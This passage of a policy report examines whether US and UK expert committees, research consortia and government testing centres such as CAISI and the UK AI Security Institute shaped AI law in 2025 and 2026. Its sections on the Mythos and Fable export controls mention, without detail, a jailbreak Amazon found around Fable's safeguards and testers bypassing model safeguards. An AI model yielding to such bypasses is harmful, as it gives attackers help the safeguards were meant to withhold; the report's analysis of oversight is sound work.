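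Companies supplied much of the rest. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *What They Are Saying*, a release published after the bill passed, that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic backed the bill and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could lead laboratories to cut back on safety and disclosure. On this account, the law's main effect is to stop companies from abandoning their existing practices, which they could have agreed to without an expert report.

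The group's contribution is easiest to see in the details. The clause that lets the public, as well as developers, report incidents closely follows its recommendation. When staff compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, they named two features that only the California bill had, both of which the group had recommended: a transparency report for each released model and an internal channel for employees to raise concerns. The yearly review of the law's definitions also reflects the group's advice, although SB 1047 had already planned for a state board to update its scope.

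The report may have mattered more as political cover. Newsom had said he would sign only a law grounded in evidence, and he had chosen the people who would assemble that evidence, so a bill built from their principles was awkward for him to veto. Anthropic's letter described SB 53 as "in keeping with direction from Governor Newsom" and his working group. Opponents quoted the experts too, on compute thresholds, company size and the danger of publishing security details, to argue that the bill had strayed from the report. Both sides could cite the report because the group had endorsed principles and left the drafting to others.

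It is less clear that the evidence changed Newsom's mind. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a test of company size. Trade groups made this point to the legislature, quoting his veto message, but he still signed the bill. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 places a lighter burden on companies. It has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no required shutdown ability, no audits and no new state board. Given his earlier bill, Wiener would probably have proposed some kind of transparency law without the report, and a bill lighter than SB 1047 might have been enough for Newsom.

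### Other states and later bills

Bommasani and colleagues noted that New York and Illinois were already considering bills with published safety protocols and annual third-party audits when the group wrote. The California committee then cited the passage of New York's bill as one reason to put audits into SB 53, so in this instance New York influenced California. It is therefore hard to credit the California report with the basic design of New York's RAISE Act.

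The two states' bills also differed in 2025. New York's gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for repeated ones. New York has since finalised the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the group had mentioned also gave Illinois its own precedent for the audits in SB 315. Later clauses in either state could still have come from the report, but this has not been shown.

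The same caution applies to AB 1405 and SB 813, two other California bills on outside checks of AI systems, which were introduced in early 2025, before the group's final report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee that put audits into SB 53. Critics of AB 1405 had already pointed to the shortage of auditors. Bauer-Kahan's interest in auditing may explain the July amendment just as well as the group's advice does, and the two probably reinforced each other.

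The group's ideas have also reached Congress through the provisions of the Great American AI Act that Bullock traced to SB 53. That draft included the kind of outside audit that California had removed nine months earlier. In California, the first official review of the law's definitions and the first public summary of reported incidents are due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology can then recommend that the legislature replace the compute and revenue tests with measures of what a model can do.

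## What have other expert committees and research consortia changed?

California's working group advised a governor who had asked for its help, and a bill on the same subject was already before the legislature. Federal bodies have rarely had both advantages. Since 2023, five of them have brought outside experts into AI policy, but their work has led to little new law or binding action. A commission that Congress set up in 2018 did better, largely because it wrote proposals for a bill that Congress passes every year.

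### How the federal government convenes experts

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outside advisers to the executive branch. It requires each committee to have a charter that states its task and members with fairly balanced points of view. Committees must also give public notice of their meetings and open them to the public unless a legal exemption applies. Officials don't have to adopt the advice, but when a committee advises the president in a public report, the president or a delegate is supposed to tell Congress within a year what the government will do about it. Statutes require some of these committees, while presidents and agencies create the others and can end them at will.

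A congressional task force is a group of legislators whom a chamber's leaders appoint to study a subject. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 doesn't apply to it, so it can hear experts in private. It can't send a bill to the floor.

In a research consortium, companies, universities and non-profits join an agency's technical work. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement to share staff, equipment and data with the agency, which doesn't pay members. Members develop tests and draft standards. They don't vote on policy, and they influence law only if legislators or regulators later rely on the resulting standards.

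### The commission that wrote for the defence bill

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in the 2018 defence act and asked it how the United States should develop and use AI for national security. Congressional committee leaders chose 12 of its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were members.

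During 2020 the commission sent Congress recommendations in batches while the committees were drafting the next defence bill, and its final report in March 2021 included draft legislative language. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for six decades, so a recommendation already written as a clause had a reliable way into law.

Commissions' counts of their own successes need checking, as this commission's record shows. It had asked for a senior steering committee on emerging technology, and the defence act that became law in January 2021 says that the defence secretary "may" establish one. A count of adopted recommendations would probably include that clause, although it doesn't require the secretary to act. The same act contains the National AI Initiative Act, which set up federal AI research programmes of a kind the commission also supported. But members of the House Science Committee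 had introduced that text as a separate bill, so the commission can't take sole credit for it.

Even after those deductions, the commission probably influenced several defence provisions, because the text, the timing and its access to the committees are all consistent with that. Its recommendations were also easy to support. They were mostly for money, staff and reorganisation, which the armed services committees were inclined to back, and hardly any imposed duties on AI companies.

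### General advice to the president

The National AI Initiative Act also created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise the president on matters such as American competitiveness, the AI workforce, research funding and legal rights. The Commerce Department chose 27 members for the first committee, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. They included the vice chair, James Manyika, who was a senior vice president at Google; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; a trade union official; and several academics.

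The National AI Advisory Committee heard more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions in its first two years and issued 18 sets of recommendations, by its own count in NAIAC (2024). NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists one more, from September 2024. Judging by their titles, eight of the 19 concerned how government agencies buy or use AI, and four concerned the safety of AI systems. In October 2023 the committee said in a statement that attention to existential risk should not distract from AI's existing risks and opportunities.

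NAIAC says that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "operationalized many" of its recommendations. It lists eight measures, including chief AI officers in federal agencies and a shared computing resource for researchers. The timing fits, because the committee's first annual report had appeared that May. But the claim comes from the committee, not from the people who wrote the order, so it doesn't establish that the committee influenced them. Some of the measures also had other origins. For example, Congress had ordered a plan for the computing resource in 2020, in the same act that created the committee.

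President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He kept the chief AI officers, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), so they have lasted the longest of the items on NAIAC's list. NAIAC may not have been the first to propose them.

The committee's most specific advice came from a subcommittee on law enforcement, which advised the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on guidance it had already issued. One proposal was to test AI tools in the field before police agencies adopt them. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the subcommittee approved a text under which OMB would "require" federal agencies to run the tests. In the published version, NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), OMB would "recommend" them. Biometric Update's headline said that agencies "must now" do the testing, although the committee had only given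 advice.

In January 2025 NAIAC voted to recommend ten priorities to the new president, including legal authority and more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body (FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*). Later that year the administration went against this advice, renaming the institute and shifting its focus towards promoting innovation.

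Trump also ordered agencies to end any advisory committee that the law didn't require. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing-industry news site, reported that the order had ended several of the national ocean agency's expert panels. The order also ended an AI committee at the General Services Administration (The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order*). A statute requires NAIAC, so it still exists. In late November 2026, however, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings or members, and gave an address for requesting a member list.

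### The Homeland Security board

Biden's order also led the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, a state governor and academics.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, based on the board's discussions, that set out what cloud providers, model developers and infrastructure operators should each do to reduce risk. The department credited the board, so this influence is documented. But the framework was voluntary and appeared after the election. In January 2025, about nine months after the board began, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board.

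### The House task force

In February 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House each appointed 12 members to a Bipartisan Task Force on AI, with Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu as co-chairs. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations, including scholarships for people who go on to do AI work in government, and plain-language notices and appeals for people affected by agency decisions that rely heavily on AI.

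Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, told FedScoop that earlier drafts had singled out individual bills, while the final version mostly flagged issues that Congress might want to take up (FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*). Dropping the bill names presumably made it easier for 24 members of two parties to sign, but it also removed the parts that Congress could have enacted directly. R Street complained that the report used "broad generalities" and left important details for later. Obernolte himself said that it would be effective only if future Congresses carried out some of its recommendations.

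Expert committees and research consortia have led to very little legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, includes one AI measure signed into law by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images. Senators introduced it six months before the task force reported.

The task force may have had more effect on its own members. Obernolte, Lieu, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs all served on it, and each later sponsored one of the 2026 bills or drafts on frontier models. Ten months of briefings probably helped them, which would be a clear case of what Weiss called enlightenment. The leaders may also have picked members who already cared about AI and would have written bills anyway. Nobody has traced a provision of those bills to the 2024 report.

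### The NIST consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the consortium began work the following January. More than 280 organisations joined to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI systems. They included non-profits and state and local governments, as well as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

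On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium. It will continue some of the earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and it aims partly to promote the use of American AI (NIST). Of its six task groups, the one on chemical and biological security is closest to catastrophic risk. NIST said it was "restarting" that group, so the group's work had evidently stopped. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from late July, said that activities should "resume in earnest" in August.

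Another group will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will pass to the private bodies that set industry standards. This is the consortium's best route to legal effect, because a law or contract can require compliance with a recognised standard. The process is slow, and so far no provision of a law or agency rule is known to have come from the consortium's work.

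The consortium's new agreement limits members to a fixed statement that they are collaborating with NIST on measurement, and the FAQs add that "any further public statements should not be made". Members may repost announcements about the work only if NIST was the original source. They must also send NIST a draft of any opinion article before publishing it, though this presumably applies only to articles about the consortium, which the FAQs don't specify. These rules stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but they would also stop a university researcher from telling the public that a company had weakened a draft standard.

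### The president's council and the report on AI risk

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of outside experts that presidents re-establish with new members. Under Biden it produced one report on AI, in April 2024, on how AI could help research on major social and global challenges. Biden had requested the report in an executive order. Council members discussed the text for nearly an hour in a public session and approved it unanimously (FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*). They proposed that agencies funding research require scientists to submit plans for responsible AI use. No agency rule has been linked to the proposal, and the executive order was revoked nine months after the report.

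Trump re-established the council in January 2025 but named no members until March 2026. In the meantime, Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat in the House, pointed out that the administration's account of its science achievements in 2025 didn't mention the council.

Only one of the first 13 members, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Two-thirds of Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, the country's main scientific honour societies (Mervis, 2026, *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*). Eight of the 13 new members had built their careers or fortunes at companies that develop, supply or finance AI, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, the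 investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia.

At its first meeting, in October 2026, Trump's Super Intelligence Force named cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as risks to address and decided to commission this council to evaluate "those and other concerns", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The force discussed no new laws or rules. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can act only through the powers of the agencies its members run.

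The US AI task force has 120 days to produce a report, which would make it due around the end of January 2027 (Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). If the council works to the same timetable, much of the policy will be in place before it finishes. The deadline for developers to hire outside auditors falls a month before the report is due. On 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

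The White House has also made symbolic use of the commission, in Knorr's sense. When the Associated Press asked about the independence of the government's AI testing centre, the White House did not address the questions and instead pointed to the force and the report Trump had commissioned (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)).

The council could still matter. It has a client who wants a report, and the 1972 act should make its final vote public, although members can discuss classified material behind closed doors. Anyone can then compare its recommendations with what the force had already decided.

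### What made a difference

| Body | Who was meant to act | Was a legal text open for change? | Did it draft legal text? | Industry members | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Congress and the Pentagon | Yes, the yearly defence bill | Yes | Yes | Already closed, in 2021 |
| NAIAC | The president and OMB | Sometimes, such as OMB guidance | Rarely | Yes | In law, but no meetings scheduled |
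| Homeland Security board | The department and infrastructure firms | No | No; it shaped voluntary guidance | Yes | Memberships ended |
| House task force | Later Congresses | No | No | No, legislators only | Ended; some members now sponsor bills |
| NIST consortium | NIST and standards bodies | No | Draft standards only | Yes | Renamed, with a new focus |
| PCAST | The president | None yet | Not yet | Most members | Re-created with new members |

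To have an effect, a committee needs a named client that wants its advice and a document that is open for change at the time. NAIAC's ten priorities had a named client, but that was not enough. The defence commission and California's group had both a willing client and an open document. The House task force, by contrast, addressed its report to future Congresses.

Draft legal text probably also helps, but there is less evidence for this. California's group wrote no clauses, but it had a legislator ready to draft them. A committee without such a legislator would be wise to write its own.

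A committee's independence from industry doesn't seem to affect whether governments take its advice, since the defence commission was chaired by a former head of Google and probably got the most into law. Independence may affect what a committee recommends, but that is harder to see from adopted text.

Whether an expert body or its advice survives a change of government depends mostly on legal form. Trump could revoke an executive order in a day, and doing so also ended the board that depended on it. A statute kept NAIAC from being abolished, but it was still neglected. The advice that lasted best had already become part of a statute or an established office.

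### Industry members

The charge of industry capture is strongest against PCAST. Several members have large investments in AI, and their advice on "accountability" would apply to their own companies. The order that re-created the council says that members shall have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The current membership fits that description poorly, since only one of the thirteen members is a university scientist. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members.

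The usual reply is that government can't do this work without the companies, which is a serious argument in the case of the NIST consortium. Developing a test for frontier models requires access to them, and the people who know how these systems fail mostly work for their developers. NIST asks members to contribute expertise, products, data or models, and a consortium of academics could not supply all of these.

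The reply is much weaker for a committee that decides what to recommend. Knowing how a model behaves doesn't make someone a good judge of whether its developer should face penalties. The NIST consortium mixes the two jobs, since companies will help write the draft standards that others may later use to test those companies' products. Publishing who proposed which change would make this easier to accept, but the consortium's rules on public statements discourage such disclosure.

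Executives would still have influence if they were removed from committees. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence, says industry pressure made Trump scale back his June 2026 order on model testing, and that the final version cut the period for checking models before release from 90 days to 30. If that is right, the companies changed the order without needing committee seats.

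California's working group avoided part of the problem by relying on test results that companies had already published. But no outside committee could have used published results to learn about the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

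## Do US government model tests affect federal decisions?

Outside advisers mostly rely on results that companies have chosen to publish, but the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test some models before their public release. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic's newest models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Nobody has shown that CAISI's results influenced either decision. A warning from Amazon seems to have had more influence, and officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month.

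### What CAISI tests, and with what authority

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's NIST. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

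Developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. Its staff assess dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and give the developer feedback. Staff can receive versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. These versions let them see what a model could do for a user who got past its protections. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years. In May 2026 the centre announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

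A developer that refused testing would break no law. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither the companies nor other federal offices have any legal duty to act on CAISI's results. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or stop giving it work without a vote in Congress.

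CAISI's budget is also modest. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times as much. Even so, Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models act as their developers intend.

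CAISI also tests foreign models. In 2025 it published a report that compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with those of leading American developers and considered their implications for national security. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, so its testers have an incentive to rate a Chinese competitor poorly. Outsiders can check the comparison only as far as CAISI discloses its tasks and settings. The comparison may still be right, but these problems limit how much of it a sceptic should take on trust. Nobody has shown that the report influenced a federal decision. Officials could also easily cite it to support policies they already favoured, which Knorr would have called symbolic use.

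### Who said what about the decisions of 2026

Most accounts of this year's decisions rely on anonymous officials, so it helps to separate public statements from private ones.

| Decision | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of CAISI's director, April | No official reason | Officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic |
| Testing agreements taken off the website, May | No official explanation | White House officials ordered it |
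| Order on pre-release review, 2 June | The order itself | A dispute over who should run the tests |
| Controls on Mythos and Fable, 12 June | Anthropic's statements | Amazon's warning, the meetings and the calls |
| Controls eased and lifted, 26 and 30 June | Letters and a post by the commerce secretary | Pressure from inside the White House and Treasury |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | Comments by OpenAI and Sam Altman | How small a part CAISI played |

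### A director, a web page and an order

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April and lasted four days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times). No account of his removal mentions a test result, but whoever chooses the director also has a say in what the centre tests and how prominently it reports the results. The Associated Press reported in November that Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

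The announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website in May. The Journal's sources said the White House wanted it taken down while officials finished an executive order. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it went on testing frontier models as before, so the deletion probably affected public information about the testing more than the testing itself.

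President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It called for a programme in which developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials had until 1 August to write the rules. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, they could see the reason for such a programme without a CAISI test.

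The order was a setback for CAISI. The Journal's sources called it a win for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who wanted security to play a bigger part in testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo the White House published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

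Within days, according to the same sources, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman and the only official the article quotes by name, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her quoted reply did not address the halt. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

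### The controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that people could get around those safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises Politico's reporting, one person familiar with the talks said that the administration had asked Amazon for its opinion. Amazon told Fortune only that governments often consult it about security.

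Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then gave it a 90-minute deadline. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable and a second model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

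NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven of the officials who took part, including Bessent, Cairncross and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but nobody from CAISI. Transformer writes that CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly heard a briefing on the model's abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it a few days before the controls. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration took place the following Monday, after both models had been offline for a weekend.

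Nobody outside the government knows what those tests found. The results might have supported the controls or undercut them, so no one has shown that CAISI's work influenced the decision. Amazon's finding probably did. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. The timing also fits. This influence is not documented, because the Commerce Department has not published its letter, and Anthropic says the letter did not specify the security concern.

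This is the clearest case in 2026 of a technical finding leading to federal action against an AI model, and the finding came from a private company with a stake in the developer. The finding is disputed. Anthropic called the bypass simple and narrow and said other public models had similar ones. Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using the same method, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that the evidence for this is unclear. Anthropic says nobody raised this suspicion during the talks.

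CAISI could have settled part of the argument by testing Amazon's prompts on Fable and its competitors and reporting whether Fable gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. It may have done so privately, but there was no neutral way to settle the dispute in public, as Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University said in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts" (Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*).

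Lutnick reversed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this decision. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls and said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the strongest statement on record that government analysis affected the outcome. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so its staff may well have done some of that analysis.

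But he didn't mention the centre or any test result. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes from his second letter, which lists Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the department to reopen access. Again, these accounts don't show whether the tests influenced the decision.

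### The delay of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, citing the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman did not object to the tests, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

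No official has said who judged the model too capable for a normal launch, or what changed before the government approved it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved, and that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several weaknesses found by British government testers but none found by CAISI. Anthropic's document for Mythos and Fable also lists none from CAISI. Because officials had stopped CAISI's reports, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or the companies left its findings out.

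### A framework outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary review framework on schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays an Axios report. But the companies had not seen the final details when they arrived for a White House briefing in early August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). People expected the framework to cover how the government decides which models are covered, how it protects the companies' secrets, and which trusted partners get early access. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, CAISI's methods may have shaped it, but nobody can compare those methods with the framework.

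Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes concentrated presidential power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. The framework is formally voluntary, but other developers will know that Anthropic refused a voluntary withdrawal in June and received a binding order the same day.

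The government agreed in September to a narrower request and then refused it on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of what it held back, 30 records on 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record of the legal authority for the framework
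- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identified partners cleared for early access to a model

The messages cover 46 pages and begin while GPT-5.6 and Mythos were still restricted, so the government was clearing partners at least five weeks before the framework existed. According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This slightly qualifies Altman's complaint, since the government seems to have chosen among customers the developers had proposed. It is still secret which customers the government turned down and whether a test influenced those decisions.

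The government's reasons for withholding the framework have also changed. In August, a White House official said the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, and said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It may have classified the framework in between. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

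### The case for secrecy and for closeness to the president

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A report that explains in detail how testers broke a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to fall under the framework, and a developer who knew the cut-off could tune a model to land just below it. Companies would also hand over less information if they expected competitors to read their customer lists.

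These reasons apply much less to the rules themselves than to test methods and customer names. Companies that missed the August briefing have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they cannot read. Nobody can check whether it treats favoured companies better, which is a fair worry after an administration has removed a director, apparently because of his former employer. Hoefer argues that each enforcement decision under the export controls becomes a precedent, and that the precedents start to work like a rule nobody had the chance to comment on. CAISI's record also counts against a blanket ban, since until June it reported how capable models were while withholding sensitive details.

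The next dispute is about who CAISI answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters say this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their best argument is what happened in June, when people in the White House made the decision about Fable, apparently without CAISI's head in the room.

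Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Informal communication makes this harder because it may leave no written record.

Both sides may be right. Access would make it more likely that someone reads the results before deciding, but it would also make unwelcome results easier to suppress. Requiring CAISI to send its results to Congress, confidentially where necessary, would reduce the risk of suppression while preserving the benefit of access. CAISI has no such duty today, and outsiders would not know if a test had gone badly for a company the president liked.

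### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous. The committee voted while Fable was offline and CAISI was under orders not to publish.

The bill would make CAISI's existing tasks permanent and raise its budget to $20 million a year. At the committee's markup in June, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger amount. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that keeps a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations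 Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the effort, but his emphasis has changed. Early in 2026 he told the committee that CAISI should focus on standards. In July he said CAISI needed money to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation". Mythos, Fable and the Hugging Face break-in all came between the two hearings and may explain the change, though he may simply have been answering a different question.

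Expert advice deserves a small share of the credit for the bill. MeriTalk says the bill builds on recommendations by the House task force that Obernolte helped to lead. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that sponsors of the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also write CAISI into law, say their bill aligns with the advice of the National AI Advisory Committee. But a Senate committee had already approved a version of the Senate bill in 2024, while the task force was still at work, so neither body can have originated the idea.

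A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, and might make it easier to hire people who want a secure job. It would not require developers to submit models or officials to read the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects CAISI to do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Hadfield doubts that funding government testers would be enough, because scientists cannot yet tell when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. She would prefer that CAISI set the standard and license private organisations to do the checking, an approach she helped develop and the Great American AI Act adopted.

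If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

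## Has the UK AI Security Institute changed British policy?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already has the money, staff and access to the head of government that CAISI's supporters want for CAISI. Ministers quote its results in letters and speeches, and the autumn 2026 Budget gave it more funding. Yet the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and nobody has traced any clause of a British statute to AISI's work.

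### Where it sits and whom it tells

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026, when the government broke up that department and split its work between two others and the Cabinet Office. In October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the old department. The reorganisation may matter little, because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. An earlier interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

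The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to an advertisement for a director. Its budget is almost six times CAISI's if CAISI's loan is counted, as Transformer does, and about eight times without the loan, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Both ratios imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The autumn Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. TechUK, a trade association for technology companies, had lobbied for an increase, so the institute's findings are not the only possible reason for it.

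The institute publishes some of its results and shares others privately with developers before they launch a model. It also briefs ministers and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on their defences. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. Safeguards were improving, but testers could still get round those of every system they tried, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

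Members of Parliament have had less access. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee asked to meet the institute. The reply came almost two months later and proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee's chair, Byrne, complained to the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work" (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute gave evidence in October.

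### The Mythos tests

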